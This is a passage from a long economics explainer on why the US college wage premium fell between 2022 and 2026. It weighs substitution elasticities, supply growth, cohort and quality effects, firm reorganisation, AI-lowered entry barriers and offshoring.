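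The 2024 result is more persuasive, because most researchers estimate the inverse elasticity and would notice if it was insignificant. But correcting for unpublished results cannot remove the assumptions about technology in the published ones.

Evidence from outside the American time series also points to a high σ. Bils, Kaymak and Wu (2024), in *Labor Substitutability among Schooling Groups*, note that schooling grew rapidly around the world between 1960 and 2010 while the pay premium for it stayed stable. If σ were low, the growth in educated workers would have cut the premium sharply unless technology had moved strongly in their favour. Given how much the world economy grew, a shift that strong would mean that technology for workers with only primary schooling had got worse. If it did not get worse, σ has to be at least about 4. This too is an assumption about technology, though a mild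 one. The estimate also concerns the long run, when employers have had decades to reorganise work, so σ could be lower over a four-year period.

### What the range does to a fall in the premium

The premium that José Azar and his co-authors measured fell by 5.1 log points between 2022 and 2026. The table uses an assumed rise of 6 log points in relative supply over the same period, chosen only for illustration. All figures are in log points.

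| σ | Effect of extra graduates on premium | Effect of demand on premium | Change in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −7.5 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| 1.5 | −4.0 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| 2 | −3.0 | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −3.6 | −14.4 |
| 5.3 | −1.1 | −4.0 | −21.0 |

At a σ of 1.5, the extra graduates explain nearly four-fifths of the fall in the premium, but at 4 they explain less than a third. The value from the 2021 working paper would imply that demand for graduates rose. The choice of σ can therefore determine whether there is any fall in employers' demand to explain.

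The last two columns change differently as σ grows. As long as supply is growing, the effect of demand on pay cannot exceed the 5.1 log point fall in the premium. The change in D has no such limit, because employers who substitute easily would want much less graduate labour at the old relative pay. Headlines reporting falls of 2 percent and 14 percent in demand for graduates may therefore be based on the same pay data.

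The timing of a change is less sensitive to σ. Bowlus and colleagues calculated the effect of technology on relative pay with σ set to 2, 3 and 4, then removed a linear trend from each series. The trends differed, but the deviations from them were almost the same and rarely exceeded 3 or 4 log points in five decades. On the skill-adjusted measure, relative supply grew almost linearly, so changing σ mostly changes the slope of estimated demand. When supply grows this steadily, pay data can show that demand changed direction around 2000, but not how far it fell in units of labour.

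### Competitive pay, two kinds of worker and fixed supply

The model assumes that pay equals what the last hour of work adds to output. Suppose a higher minimum wage raises non-graduates' average pay by 2 log points. Employers in the model would cut non-graduates' hours, relative supply would rise, and the formula would correctly give no change in D. But if employers had been paying these workers less than their work added to output, because the workers had few other job options, they might keep everyone on for the same hours. The formula would then wrongly give a fall in demand for graduates of 3 log points with σ at 1.5, or 8 with σ at 4.

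The model also has only two kinds of labour. Acemoglu and Autor point out that it does little to explain the large declines in real pay among less skilled men. Treating graduates as one group can hide changes within it. If demand fell by 10 log points for the most junior fifth of graduate labour and rose by 2.5 for the rest, D would barely move.

Economists disagree about how easily employers can substitute between workers of different ages. David Card and Thomas Lemieux showed in 2001 that the rise in the graduate wage premium between 1975 and 1995 was largely confined to younger workers, which should not happen if graduates of all ages are interchangeable. Bowlus and colleagues reply that the rise followed particular generations as they aged, stopping around 1990 for workers with 5 years of experience, around 2000 for those with 15, and around 2010 for those with 25. They attribute this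 to later generations of graduates being more skilled relative to non-graduates of the same age. Bengali and colleagues keep the age groups separate but estimate an elasticity of substitution of roughly 9 to 13 between workers of different age and sex with the same education, so employers can swap them fairly easily.

Finally, the model treats the supply of graduates as fixed in the short run. The number of people with degrees changes slowly, but the hours they work can respond to pay within months. If strong demand draws more graduates into work, pay and supply rise together, and the regression understates how much extra graduates lower pay, so the estimate of σ is too high. Havranek and colleagues found that methods that ignore this problem tend to produce larger elasticities. Employers may also choose technology to suit the workers available, in which case D depends on supply.

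The split between supply and demand can mislead even when σ is known. Graduates who lose their jobs and stop working drop out of measured supply, which limits the fall in pay for the graduates who remain. The decomposition counts this as a supply effect, although weaker demand caused it.

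## What has the decomposition shown for the United States up to 2026?

The canonical model can reproduce the college wage premium up to the mid-1990s from the actual supply of graduates and a steady rise in demand for them. The premium fell in the 1970s, when graduate labour grew fast, and rose after 1980, when it grew more slowly. Katz extends the record to 1914–2023. The slides for Katz's talk attribute about three-quarters of the change in the premium's trend between 1939–79 and the years since 1980 to slower growth in supply, and a quarter to faster growth in demand. Average schooling at age 30 rose by nearly 0.8 years per decade between the 1876 and 1951 US birth cohorts, but by only 0.27 years per decade between the 1951 and 1993 cohorts.

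With supply growing slowly, steadily rising demand should have kept pushing the premium up. When the model stopped fitting the data depends on the version used. A trend fitted to 1961–1996 predicts too high a premium from the late 1990s, while the version in Goldin and Katz's 2008 book fits until around 2015. Katz finds that the premium has been flat since then and below the model's prediction in the 2020s, most of all after the pandemic. He estimates that rising returns to education account for 75 percent of the growth in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but 33 percent between 2000 and 2023.

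Some of the shortfall may come from the minimum wage, whose effects on pay can be mistaken for a shift in demand. In *The Race Between Education, Technology, and Institutions*, Vogel (2022) adds minimum wages, unemployment and employers' power over pay to the model. He finds that including the minimum wage improves the model's predictions for years outside the sample. According to Katz's slides, this makes the slowdown in demand since the 1990s smaller.

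### Slower demand growth or easier substitution

Bengali and colleagues estimate the model separately for the years before and after 1996. The first three rows of the table come from their regressions, and the last row is the third row multiplied by σ.

| | 1961–1996 | 1997–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in premium per log point of extra relative supply | −0.40 | −0.17 |
| Implied σ | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Growth of premium if supply stood still, log points a year | 2.0 | 0.5 |
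| Implied growth in demand index D, percent a year | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Demand for graduates kept growing in the second period, at about three-fifths of its earlier pace. Its effect on pay fell to a quarter of its earlier size, because employers had apparently become more willing to replace graduates with high-school graduates. The later estimate of σ is imprecise. The coefficient behind it has a standard error of 0.07, which gives a conventional 95 percent interval for σ from about 3 to more than 30.

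Their preferred version covers all 62 years at once and lets both σ and the demand trend change smoothly. They use it to split each year's change in the premium into a demand part and a supply part, counting a change in σ as demand because σ describes how employers produce. By this accounting, demand raised the premium at a fairly stable rate until the mid-1980s, then by smaller amounts, and lowered it from around 2010. Supply lowered the premium until about 2005, with its largest effects before 1980. They conclude that demand is the main reason for the stagnation.

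After about 2005 the supply part turns positive, which would mean that extra graduates raise graduates' relative pay. Bengali and colleagues hesitate to put much weight on this, because regressions on shorter windows of years still give the usual negative sign. The two parts must add up to the total, which was close to zero in these years. If the supply part is too high, the demand part is therefore too low, and some of the estimated fall in demand after 2010 comes from that error. A simpler version, with σ constant and a curved demand trend, shows no reversal in demand before 2023. Its coefficients imply that demand was still adding roughly 0.8 log points a year to the premium at the end of the sample. It explains 83 percent of the variation, compared with 86 percent when σ can drift. Demand growth slows in every version, but demand falls outright only when σ is allowed to drift.

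It is also hard to say how much of the slowdown is due to weaker skill-biased technical change and how much to rising substitutability. In the formula, the effect of a change in σ is proportional to log relative supply, which depends on the units used to count graduate labour. Counting each graduate hour as two would leave the total demand effect the same but move part of it from one cause to the other.

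The supply of graduates alone is a poor explanation for why the graduate wage premium rose in the 1980s but was flat in the 2010s. McKay reports that growth in the number of graduates pulled the premium down by about as much in both decades.

Generative AI isn't needed to explain this pattern, which Bengali told McKay began well before it. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* offers one possible explanation for the earlier slowdown. Its model assumes that skilled workers are better at learning new technologies, and that each technology becomes standardized as it ages, so other workers can use it too. Text data show that the creation of new technologies sped up in the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s. With those changes as input, the model produces a 32 percent rise in the skill premium that starts to reverse in the 2010s. *Practice Makes Perfect* also cautions that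 the premium's long rise had ended before 2022, which matters when interpreting any fall reported since then.

### The fall after 2022

José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín use supply-and-demand accounting to interpret the 5.1 log point fall in the graduate wage premium between 2022 and 2026. According to their abstract, as posted on Marginal Revolution, the fall reflects "the first sustained negative relative demand growth" in a series that starts in 1914. They link about 28 percent of the fall to AI exposure but describe the pattern as noncausal.

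Earlier research by the Cleveland Fed, using data up to 2022, found a shift towards growth in labour efficiency that favours neither education group. According to McKay, its economists expected graduates to still earn 76 percent more than other workers in 2042. They measured a gap of 90 percent for recent years, so this would be a decline of about 8 log points over two decades. Azar and his co-authors find a fall of 5 log points in four years, although they use hourly instead of weekly pay.

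The College Investor reports that graduates' real hourly pay fell by about 2 percent between 2022 and 2026, the first such fall in data going back to 1979, while other workers' pay rose by 3.3 percent. In logarithms, the rise for non-graduates accounts for about three-fifths of the narrowing in the pay gap. An explanation that covers only the loss of graduate work therefore leaves more than half of the narrowing unexplained, unless the same cause also raised other workers' pay.

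The comparison with 1914 is fairly weak evidence because the early part of such a series has very few observations. Katz's version starts with the 1915 Iowa state census and then uses federal data from 1940, so it would not show a four-year fall in demand during the 1920s. The monthly earnings questions that Azar et al. use for recent years began only in 1979, so the long series also has to join different surveys.

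Their finding need not contradict that of Bengali and colleagues, who have demand pulling the premium down from about 2010, because the two results measure different things. When σ is fixed, a flat premium and growing graduate numbers mean that demand for graduates grew as fast as their supply. Fixed-σ accounting therefore gives positive demand growth for the 2010s, and the growth turns negative only if the premium falls far enough. Katz's shortfall is a third measure, the distance from an upward trend.

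### Why the surveys disagree

The direction of the college wage premium after the pandemic depends on which pay data one uses, even within the Current Population Survey. In the San Francisco Fed's *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity*, Bengali, Valletta, Zhao and Marcus Sander used the survey's earnings records and found that the premium rose from about 68 percent in 2000 to 79 percent in the mid-2010s, then fell to 75 percent in 2022. In a later paper, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao used the survey's annual income supplement and found that the premium fell from 79 percent in 2000 to 75 percent in 2023, though it edged up after the pandemic.

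Bengali and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the recent rise conflicts with work by David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, who found faster wage gains among less educated workers during the pandemic and early recovery. They suggest the difference may come from the pay measure, the adjustments for workers' traits, or other differences in method.

The choice of pay measure alone could matter a good deal. The annual supplement yields weekly pay, which is a year's earnings divided by the weeks worked, while the monthly questions yield hourly pay. If graduates' weekly pay stayed at $1,500 but their working week lengthened from 40 hours to 42, their hourly pay would fall by nearly 5 log points, about the size of the whole fall since 2022.

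Estimates also depend on which workers are compared. Bengali and colleagues compare full-time workers aged 25 to 64 who have exactly a four-year degree with those who have exactly a high-school diploma. Azar and colleagues use much broader groups, with teenagers and part-timers in the lower-paid one. If pay rose fastest in low-wage jobs after the pandemic, that broader lower-paid group would show more of the gain. The choice changes the level even within one source. For 2015, EPI puts graduates' pay 56 percent above that of comparable high-school graduates, while its series comparing graduates with all workers without a degree gives 68 percent.

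Two technical choices probably matter less: how to treat top earners and how to treat missing answers about pay. Bengali and colleagues estimate what the best-paid would have reported without the cap on published earnings. In the monthly data, the Census Bureau changed its method for top earners in 2023, but that change would hide part of a fall in the premium, so it cannot have created one. The Census Bureau also fills in missing answers about pay with estimates, which is called imputation. Bengali and colleagues and the Cleveland Fed exclude these estimates. When Bengali and colleagues put them back and removed the adjustment for top earners, their main results hardly changed.

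The disagreement also concerns only the start of the fall. The annual-income series in Katz and in Bengali and colleagues end in 2023. EPI's hourly series dropped from 0.521 to 0.510 between 2022 and 2023, its lowest value since 2009, but it had dropped almost as much in 2017 and then recovered. If that series is a guide, about four-fifths of the fall that Azar and colleagues report came after 2023, beyond the end of the annual-income series.

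The BLS's median weekly pay for full-time workers aged 25 and over is a rough check up to the third quarter of 2026. Medians are also unaffected by the treatment of top earners. BLS (2026) put the median for people with at least a bachelor's degree at $1,763 in the first quarter of 2026, $1,768 in the second and $1,752 in the third. The medians for high-school graduates were $977, $994 and $993. Generations College's *Earning Outcomes Data* (2026) reproduces the official medians for earlier years. The table gives the gap between the two medians in log points and compares the same quarters of different years because the figures are not seasonally adjusted.

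| | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 58.8 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| Second quarter | 59.5 | 61.3 | 57.6 |
| Third quarter | 59.0 | 58.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 59.1 | 60.4 | 57.8 |

The gap narrowed by 2.6 log points between 2022 and 2026, about half the fall that Azar and his co-authors found. Measured from 2021, it narrowed by only 1.3 log points, because early 2022 was unusually good for graduates. The figures are also noisy, with the gap falling by more than 4 log points between the second and fourth quarters of 2022. The gap also narrowed in a sample that excludes young and part-time workers, so the narrowing isn't confined to those groups, though it is probably smaller among full-time adults.

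### Did demand fall, or only stop growing?

If the premium fell by 5.1 log points over the four years, the formula for the change in D implies that demand fell only if supply grew by less than 5.1 × σ log points. The table gives this threshold as a yearly rate, along with the threshold for the smaller fall in the official medians.

| σ | Break-even supply growth, premium down 5.1 | Break-even supply growth, premium down 2.6 |
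|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 1.8 percent a year | 0.9 percent a year |
| 1.62 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 3.9 |

Demand fell if supply grew more slowly than the break-even rate in the table, and rose if supply grew faster. Demand clearly rose in the 1970s. By Katz and Murphy's figures, supply grew about 3.6 percent a year from 1971 to 1979, well above a break-even rate of about 2 percent.

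This time actual supply growth is close to the break-even rate at conventional values of σ. McKay's figures for graduates' share of the labour force, 31 percent in 2000 and 45 percent in January 2025, imply that the ratio of graduates to everyone else grew by about 2.4 percent a year. This is only a rough measure of relative supply because it counts people aged 25 and over without adjusting for hours or productivity. With σ at 1.62, demand would have risen by about 1 log point over the four years after 2022 if supply had kept growing at that rate, and fallen by about 1 log point if supply had grown at the 1.9 percent a year that Bowlus and colleagues measured for 1982–2008.

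Supply growth may well have slowed. Fox (2026) notes in *College graduates are down but not out in the job market* that the share of high-school graduates going on to college has slipped over the past decade. Graduates were 45.4 percent of employed people aged 25 and over in January 2026, close to their 45 percent share of the labour force a year earlier, although the shares have different denominators. The College Investor reports that Azar and his co-authors find demand falling in every year from 2022 to 2026 while the number of graduates kept growing. With σ near 1.6, this finding requires supply to have grown by less than about 2 percent a year on average.

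At higher values of σ, the estimated change in demand is clearly negative. With σ at 4, demand fell unless supply grew by more than 5 percent a year, and recent growth has been far slower. With σ at 6, the value Bengali and colleagues estimate for the years since 1997, the fall in demand would be over 20 log points.

The break from the years just before 2022 is easier to establish. In EPI's hourly series the premium was 0.519 in 2015 and 0.521 in 2022, so demand for graduates must have grown about as fast as their supply. From 2022 to 2026 the premium fell by about 1.3 log points a year. If σ is 1.62, demand grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than supply, or about 1 point more slowly based on the official medians. The gap does not depend on how fast supply grew, and a σ above 1.62 would make it larger.

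## Could changes in the number or mix of graduates explain the fall?

The formula for the relative demand shift treats graduates as one quantity, measured in hours weighted by pay. But graduates differ in age and ability, employers may reorganise work when graduates become plentiful, and AI may let people without degrees do jobs that used to require a degree. Any of these can lower the college wage premium, or make the formula show a fall in demand, even if employers want graduates' work as much as before.

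### A crowd of young graduates

New graduates compete mostly with each other, since a 25-year-old can rarely take a 50-year-old's job. Card and Lemieux (2001), in *Can Falling Supply Explain the Rising Return to College for Younger Men?*, added this to the canonical model to explain why the premium had risen mainly among younger workers. In their cohort model, the premium for age group j is

log premium for j = constant for j + demand term − (1/σ) × ln(S/U) − (1/σ_A) × [ln(S_j/U_j) − ln(S/U)]

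S_j and U_j are the graduate and non-graduate labour supplied by that age group. The term with σ is the usual effect of graduate numbers across the whole economy, which is the same for every age. The last term matters only if an age group has gained more or fewer graduates than the rest. That term depends on a second elasticity, σ_A, which measures how easily employers replace workers of one age with equally educated workers of another. Card and Lemieux put σ at about 2.1 and σ_A between 4 and 6.

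Economists first estimate σ_A by comparing age groups within the same year. Anything that affects graduates of all ages equally, including a general change in demand, cancels out in that comparison, so they don't have to guess the path of D. But the method assumes that demand does not shift between age groups, which would be false if AI replaced junior staff.

Suppose the youngest workers supply a fifth of all labour, and the ratio of graduates to non-graduates rises by 15 log points among them but stays the same at other ages. Relative supply in the whole economy then rises by about 3 log points. With σ at 2.1 and no change in demand, the premium changes as follows, in log points:

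| | σ_A = 5 | σ_A = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers | −3.8 | −2.4 |
| Older workers | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| All workers | −1.4 | −1.4 |

The average doesn't depend on σ_A, so a large number of young graduates does not distort the standard calculation for the whole workforce, though it does distort one for young workers. An economist who combined the 3.8-point fall for young workers with the growth in supply across all ages would get a demand shift of 2.1 × (−3.8) + 3, or about −5 log points, even though demand had not changed.

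American employers seem to swap workers of different ages more readily than they used to. When Bengali and colleagues divide workers by age alone, their estimates imply a σ_A of about 7 for 1961–1996 and about 12 for 1997–2023. An increase in the number of young graduates would therefore lower their pay less today than in the 1970s.

Britain is a tougher test of the cohort model because university enrolment there jumped between 1988 and 1994. *The UK as a Technological Follower* (Blundell, Green and Jin, 2021) reports that 16 percent of people born in 1965–69 obtained a degree, compared with 34 percent of those born in 1975–79. The ratio of graduates to others was therefore about 2.7 times as high in the younger cohort, a rise of 100 log points. With σ_A at 5, that rise should have left the younger cohort's premium about 20 log points below the older one's.

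Economists disagree about whether the premium for young British graduates fell at all. Goos (2007) found that the expansion lowered it for the youngest workers, as the cohort model implies. Walker and Zhu, in *The college wage premium and the expansion of higher education* (2008), pooled surveys from 1994 to 2006 and found no significant fall for men and a large but insignificant rise for women. They had reported a fall in an earlier paper with data to 2003, but revised that conclusion after adding later years. With data up to 2016, Blundell and colleagues estimate a σ_A above 25, which would mean that the size of a graduate's own cohort has almost no effect on their premium. I find the longer series more convincing, so the crowding effect in Britain was probably small.

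### Less selective universities

When universities admit more people, the average ability of graduates may fall. The average ability of non-graduates falls too, because the ablest people in that group now go to university. If 100 people are ranked by ability from 1 (lowest) to 100 (highest) and the top 20 go to university, the average rank is 90.5 among graduates and 40.5 among the rest. If the top 40 go instead, the averages are 80.5 and 30.5. Both averages are 10 lower, but the gap between them is still 50.

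Britain's university expansion changed the mix of graduates. Ichino, Rustichini and Zanella (2026), in *College, cognitive ability, and socioeconomic disadvantage*, used data that include a measure of people's ability before university. They found that the expansion mostly drew in less able students from well-off families. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, the average ability of graduates fell by about 13 percent of a standard deviation, and the average ability of people who stopped at high school also fell. The graduate wage premium, calculated over lifetime earnings, stayed flat overall, but it fell among the most able people and rose among the less able.

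Blundell and colleagues had no ability scores, so they calculated the largest fall in the premium that the changing mix of people could have hidden. They divided the larger graduate population into "stayers", who would have gone to university anyway, and "joiners", who would not. In the worst case, the joiners are the lowest-paid graduates, so removing enough people from the bottom of the pay distribution leaves only the stayers. In the best case, the joiners are as good as the stayers, so nobody needs to be removed. After a matching adjustment for high-school workers, they found that the premium for an unchanged mix of people fell by at most 5 log points between the 1965–69 and 1975–79 cohorts. This is far less than the 20-point fall that the cohort model predicts with σ_A at 5. For people born in 1985–89, the worst case is a fall of about 15 log points.

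For the United States, Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues (2025), in *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth*, give more weight to the quality of workers than to the price of skill. In their model, a worker's pay is the price of a unit of skill times the units the worker supplies. People choose whether to go to college and how much of their working time to spend learning, and cohorts differ in starting skill and ability to learn. The researchers fit the model to census data on the pay of men working full time between 1940 and 2020, following each cohort as it ages. Their college group includes anyone with some college education.

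They find that the price of college-level skill relative to other skill barely changed in 80 years, but the amount of skill per worker did change. In 1980 there were half as many college workers as other workers, but the two groups supplied equal amounts of skill. By 2000 their numbers were equal and college workers supplied twice as much. Starting skill and the ability to learn both declined among recent cohorts, and they declined faster among people without college.

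Fonseca and colleagues then reran the model, each time holding one factor at its 1970 level. The table shows how much college workers would have earned in 2020 for each dollar earned by other workers.

| Fixed at its 1970 level | College pay per dollar of other pay, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the estimated model) | 1.93 |
| Starting skill and ability to learn | 1.59 |
| Skill-biased technical change | 1.97 |
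| Share of each cohort going to college | 3.03 |

Removing skill-biased technical change slightly raises the premium, which looks odd. Without it, less educated workers in the model supply much less skill, partly because they benefit indirectly when graduates become more productive. The last row shows how much growth in college attendance has held the premium down.

Quality in this model is also a residual. Fonseca and colleagues infer it from the level and slope of each cohort's pay over its career, so anything that held back a particular cohort's pay would count as lower quality. They themselves suggest that the decline in learning may reflect changes in the job market, such as fewer moves between employers. The British ability scores are better evidence that graduates changed, though they show only a modest change over three decades.

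The decomposition records a fall in graduates' average ability as a fall in demand for them, just as it would if their tools got worse. Suppose the average graduate's relative productivity falls by 3 log points while hours and everything else stay the same. Graduate skill becomes scarcer, so with σ at 1.6 its relative price rises by 3/1.6, or 1.9 log points, and the measured premium falls by the remaining 1.1. The formula then gives a demand shift of 1.6 × (−1.1), or about −1.8 log points. With σ at 4, the same fall in productivity gives a demand shift of −9.

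A decline in graduate quality can affect the premium over decades, but four years is too short for it to explain much of the 5.1-point fall between 2022 and 2026. To cause the whole fall, it would have to lower the average graduate's relative productivity by about 14 log points if σ is 1.6, or 7 if σ is 4. Assuming a 40-year working life, people who graduated in those four years make up about a tenth of graduate workers. If σ is 4, they would have to be about two-thirds less productive than the graduates they replaced. If σ is 1.6, the average would not fall enough even if they produced nothing.

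### Employers who adapt to a supply of graduates

The British graduate premium is also hard to explain with ordinary supply and demand. The share of people with a degree rose from 11 percent in 1993 to about three times that in 2016, yet the ratio of graduates' median hourly pay to that of high-school workers hardly changed. The canonical model can explain this only if demand for graduates grew at almost exactly the same pace as their supply for more than two decades.

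Blundell and colleagues checked this across 19 regions. Among people aged 30 to 34, graduate hours relative to high-school hours rose by about 110 log points in Northern Ireland and 150 in London between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s. Regional pay gaps mostly changed by less than 10 percent, and these changes were not clearly linked to the growth in graduates.

Graduates might have moved to regions where demand for them was growing. Blundell and colleagues therefore used regional differences in past birth rates. Regions with many residents born in the 1970s gained more graduates when universities expanded, for reasons unrelated to employers' later decisions. The estimated effect of relative supply on the premium is still slightly positive and statistically insignificant. The lower end of its confidence interval is −0.05, compared with Katz and Murphy's estimate of −0.709 for the United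 States. Taken literally, the interval implies a σ of at least 20, or almost perfect substitution between graduates and other workers. Blundell and colleagues find this unreasonable and conclude that the canonical model doesn't describe Britain in these years.

Instead, they propose that firms choose between two ways of organising work. In a centralised firm, managers coordinate and everyone else does a narrow part of the job. In a decentralised firm, workers use information technology to coordinate among themselves, which suits graduates better. Suppose a centralised firm needs 8 hours of non-graduate work and 2 hours of graduate work to make one unit of output, while a decentralised firm needs 4 hours of non-graduate work and 4.5 hours of graduate work. At $25 an hour for non-graduates and $40 for graduates, a unit costs $280 with either method, and no other pair of wages makes both methods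 cost $280.

If more graduates arrive and their pay falls slightly, decentralised firms become cheaper to run. More firms then decentralise and hire graduates until pay is back at $40 and $25. The ratio of graduate to non-graduate hours can rise from 0.25, when every firm is centralised, to 1.125, when none is, without changing the premium. Relative supply rises by 150 log points over that range, so the formula gives a demand shift of +150 log points, even though only the number of graduates changed and firms had the same two methods available throughout.

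Workplace surveys support this explanation. Blundell and colleagues found that decentralised working spread most in areas where the graduate share had grown most, and that less educated workers gained the most control over their own work. The second finding fits the explanation because many graduates were already managers. The flat premium is weaker evidence because Blundell and colleagues designed their model to produce it.

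This could mislead anyone interpreting a sudden fall. Once every firm has decentralised, further growth in the number of graduates lowers the premium in the ordinary way. Pay could therefore stay flat for years while graduate numbers grew, then start to drop when firms had finished reorganising. The formula would show demand no longer growing, even though no new technology had caused the change. Blundell and colleagues find a small, statistically insignificant decline in the British premium after 2010 that might fit this explanation. It is a less natural explanation for the United States, which they describe as the country that developed these methods first. It would also be a coincidence if American firms had run out of room to reorganise just as generative AI arrived.

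Inventors, as well as employers, may respond to the number of graduates. Daron Acemoglu argued in 1998 that a larger pool of graduates makes it more profitable to develop tools for them. The premium falls at first, before the tools exist, then recovers as they arrive, and can end up higher than it started if σ is large enough. On this view, the university boom lowered the American premium in the 1970s and helped to raise it in the 1980s. Blundell and colleagues think the theory fits the United States better than Britain. They reject it for Britain because, with their high estimates of σ, it would imply that extra graduates raised the premium a good deal.

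Pedro Carneiro, Kai Liu and Kjell Salvanes studied the colleges that Norway opened in the 1970s, which increased the supply of skilled workers in some municipalities but not others. Skilled workers' pay rose where the supply grew, and firms there invested more in research and development. If demand had followed an ordinary downward-sloping curve, the larger supply would have lowered skilled workers' pay.

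If demand follows supply, some of the slowdown in relative demand for graduates since the 1990s could be a delayed effect of slower growth in graduate numbers long before. The relative supply of graduates in the United States grew less than half as fast after 1982 as before, which would have given firms and inventors less reason to develop work for graduates in the decades that followed. This could help to explain a gradual weakening, but the response takes many years, so it is unlikely to produce a sharp turn in 2022.

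### AI that brings in more workers

AI could also increase the number of people able to do skilled work. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes a nurse practitioner who can take on parts of a diagnosis that used to need a doctor, and a paralegal who can produce documents that used to need a lawyer. Doctors and lawyers would then face more competition and could lose pay, even if demand for diagnoses and contracts stayed the same or rose.

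Hosseini and Lichtinger measured this with official descriptions of 19,265 tasks in 923 American occupations. They used large language models to score the expertise that each task requires, first without AI and then for a worker with a capable AI assistant. They also estimated which tasks AI could take over completely. An occupation's entry barrier falls when AI takes over its hardest tasks or makes the remaining ones easier. They counted how many more workers would clear the lower barrier.

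The pool of qualified workers grows more in occupations that require more expertise, but this effect fades at the very top because few workers are close to qualifying. AI's productivity gains, by contrast, rise almost steadily with expertise. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's simple model of the economy, the productivity gains increase pay inequality between occupations, and the lower barriers to entry offset only part of that increase.

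A second model includes the cost of switching jobs, estimated from the time needed to retrain from each occupation to every other. In this model, easier retraining alone lowers long-run pay inequality between occupations by about 9 percent. About 80 percent of that reduction happens within nine years. If the same share of the remaining reduction happened each year, roughly half of the total would happen in the first four years, or less if employers took time to adopt the tools.

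These changes in pay are simulated, not observed. The scores come from language models' judgements about what AI can do, which are difficult to check, and the simulations leave out new tasks and the speed of adoption. A study of job advertisements in 39 countries, cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, offers some outside support. It found that after ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose where automation raised the expertise a job needed, but not where it lowered it.

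If people without degrees moved into graduate occupations, the surveys would still count them as non-graduates, so measured relative supply would not change. Their pay would rise, and graduates' pay would tend to fall. If the premium fell by 2 log points as a result, the formula would give a demand shift of −3.2 with σ at 1.6. This resembles the case of AI as uncounted skilled labour, except that the extra workers are people and the surveys record their occupations. If this explained the fall since 2022, the share of non-graduates in jobs that usually require a degree should have risen, which we would have no reason to expect if AI were replacing graduates directly.

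### Did graduate numbers speed up after 2022?

If extra graduates caused the fall in the premium, their numbers should have started growing faster at about the time the premium began to fall. If demand had kept growing as it did before 2022, and σ is 1.62, growth in relative supply would have had to rise from about 2.4 percent a year to about 4.5 percent to produce the whole fall. That is about as fast as relative supply grew during the university expansion of the 1960s and 1970s. With σ at 4, it would have had to grow by over 7 percent a year.

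Recent figures show much slower growth in the supply of graduates than that. Graduates made up 45 percent of the labour force in January 2025 and 45.4 percent of employed people in January 2026. If the two shares are comparable, the ratio of graduates to others grew by about 1.6 percent in a year. The true growth was probably lower, because graduates are less likely to be unemployed and so usually make up a slightly larger share of employed people than of the labour force. If the 45 percent was rounded up from 44.5, growth would be about 3.6 percent. That is just enough to explain the smaller fall in the official medians, which needs supply growth of about 3.5 percent.

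The figures by age and sex do not show a surge in supply at the right time either. In Bengali and colleagues' series, relative supply grew at a mostly steady pace from the early 1980s to 2023. The main exception is women, particularly young women, whose graduate labour grew faster after 2000. Graduate labour overtook high-school labour around 2010 among women, and only near the end of the series among men. By 2023 women supplied almost 50 percent more graduate labour than high-school labour. This acceleration may have contributed to the long stagnation of the premium, which happened over the same period, but it began two decades too early to explain a fall after 2022.

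The young people who entered the job market after 2022 probably did not include unusually many graduates either, because a smaller share of high-school graduates was going on to college. In the cohort model, slower growth in the number of young graduates would protect their premium relative to that of older workers. If the premium has fallen most among the young, cohort size is therefore a poor explanation, and weaker demand for junior graduates in particular becomes more likely.

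The timing is different in Europe. In *Working in an Immaterial World*, O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi (2026) studied industries in the United States, Britain and six EU countries between 1995 and 2019. The graduate premium began to fall in most countries and industries in the early 2000s, before the financial crisis, and fell faster after 2005. O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi attribute the fall mainly to the growing supply of graduates, and this result held across different estimation methods, periods and industries. Information technology still favoured graduates, and in the industries that create AI the link between technology and the premium became stronger after 2005.

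O'Mahony and colleagues' results conflict with the British work by Blundell and colleagues, in which extra graduates did not lower pay. O'Mahony and colleagues compare industries and use direct measures of investment in technology, while Blundell and colleagues compare regions and people of the same age, so it is still unclear how much pay responds to supply. But the European decline, which came before generative AI, shows that the graduate premium can fall for well over a decade even while technology favours graduates.

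The same explanation applies less to the United States, where higher education was already large. Ichino and colleagues report that enrolment after high school has grown about 1.6-fold there since 1970, compared with 3.8-fold in France, 4.1-fold in Italy and 5.5-fold in Britain.

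## Could offshoring, remote work or the business cycle have lowered demand for graduates instead?

Graduate numbers probably grew too slowly after 2022 to explain the whole fall in the college wage premium, so demand for graduates seems to have weakened relative to demand for other workers. AI is one possible reason, but in the same years American firms also moved office work abroad, let graduates work from home and hired less as interest rates rose, while pay in low-wage jobs was rising. Each of these can make the formula show a fall in demand.

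Any explanation has to fit both the 5.1 log point fall in the graduate premium, most of which seems to have come after 2023, and the fact that graduates' real pay fell while other workers' rose.

### Offshoring used to favour graduates

Offshoring means moving work to another country, either to a foreign supplier or to a firm's own staff there. Its effect on the premium depends on whose work firms move. Suppose a firm employs 40 graduates and 60 other workers. Moving the work of 10 non-graduates abroad raises its ratio of graduates to others by 18 log points, from 40:60 to 40:50. Moving the work of 5 graduates instead lowers the ratio by 13 log points, to 35:60.

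In the 1980s American manufacturers mostly moved less skilled work abroad. Feenstra and Hanson (1996), in *Globalization, Outsourcing, and Wage Inequality*, combined import data with each industry's purchases of inputs between 1972 and 1990. They found that foreign outsourcing could account for 31 to 51 percent of the rise in relative demand for skilled labour in American manufacturing during the 1980s.

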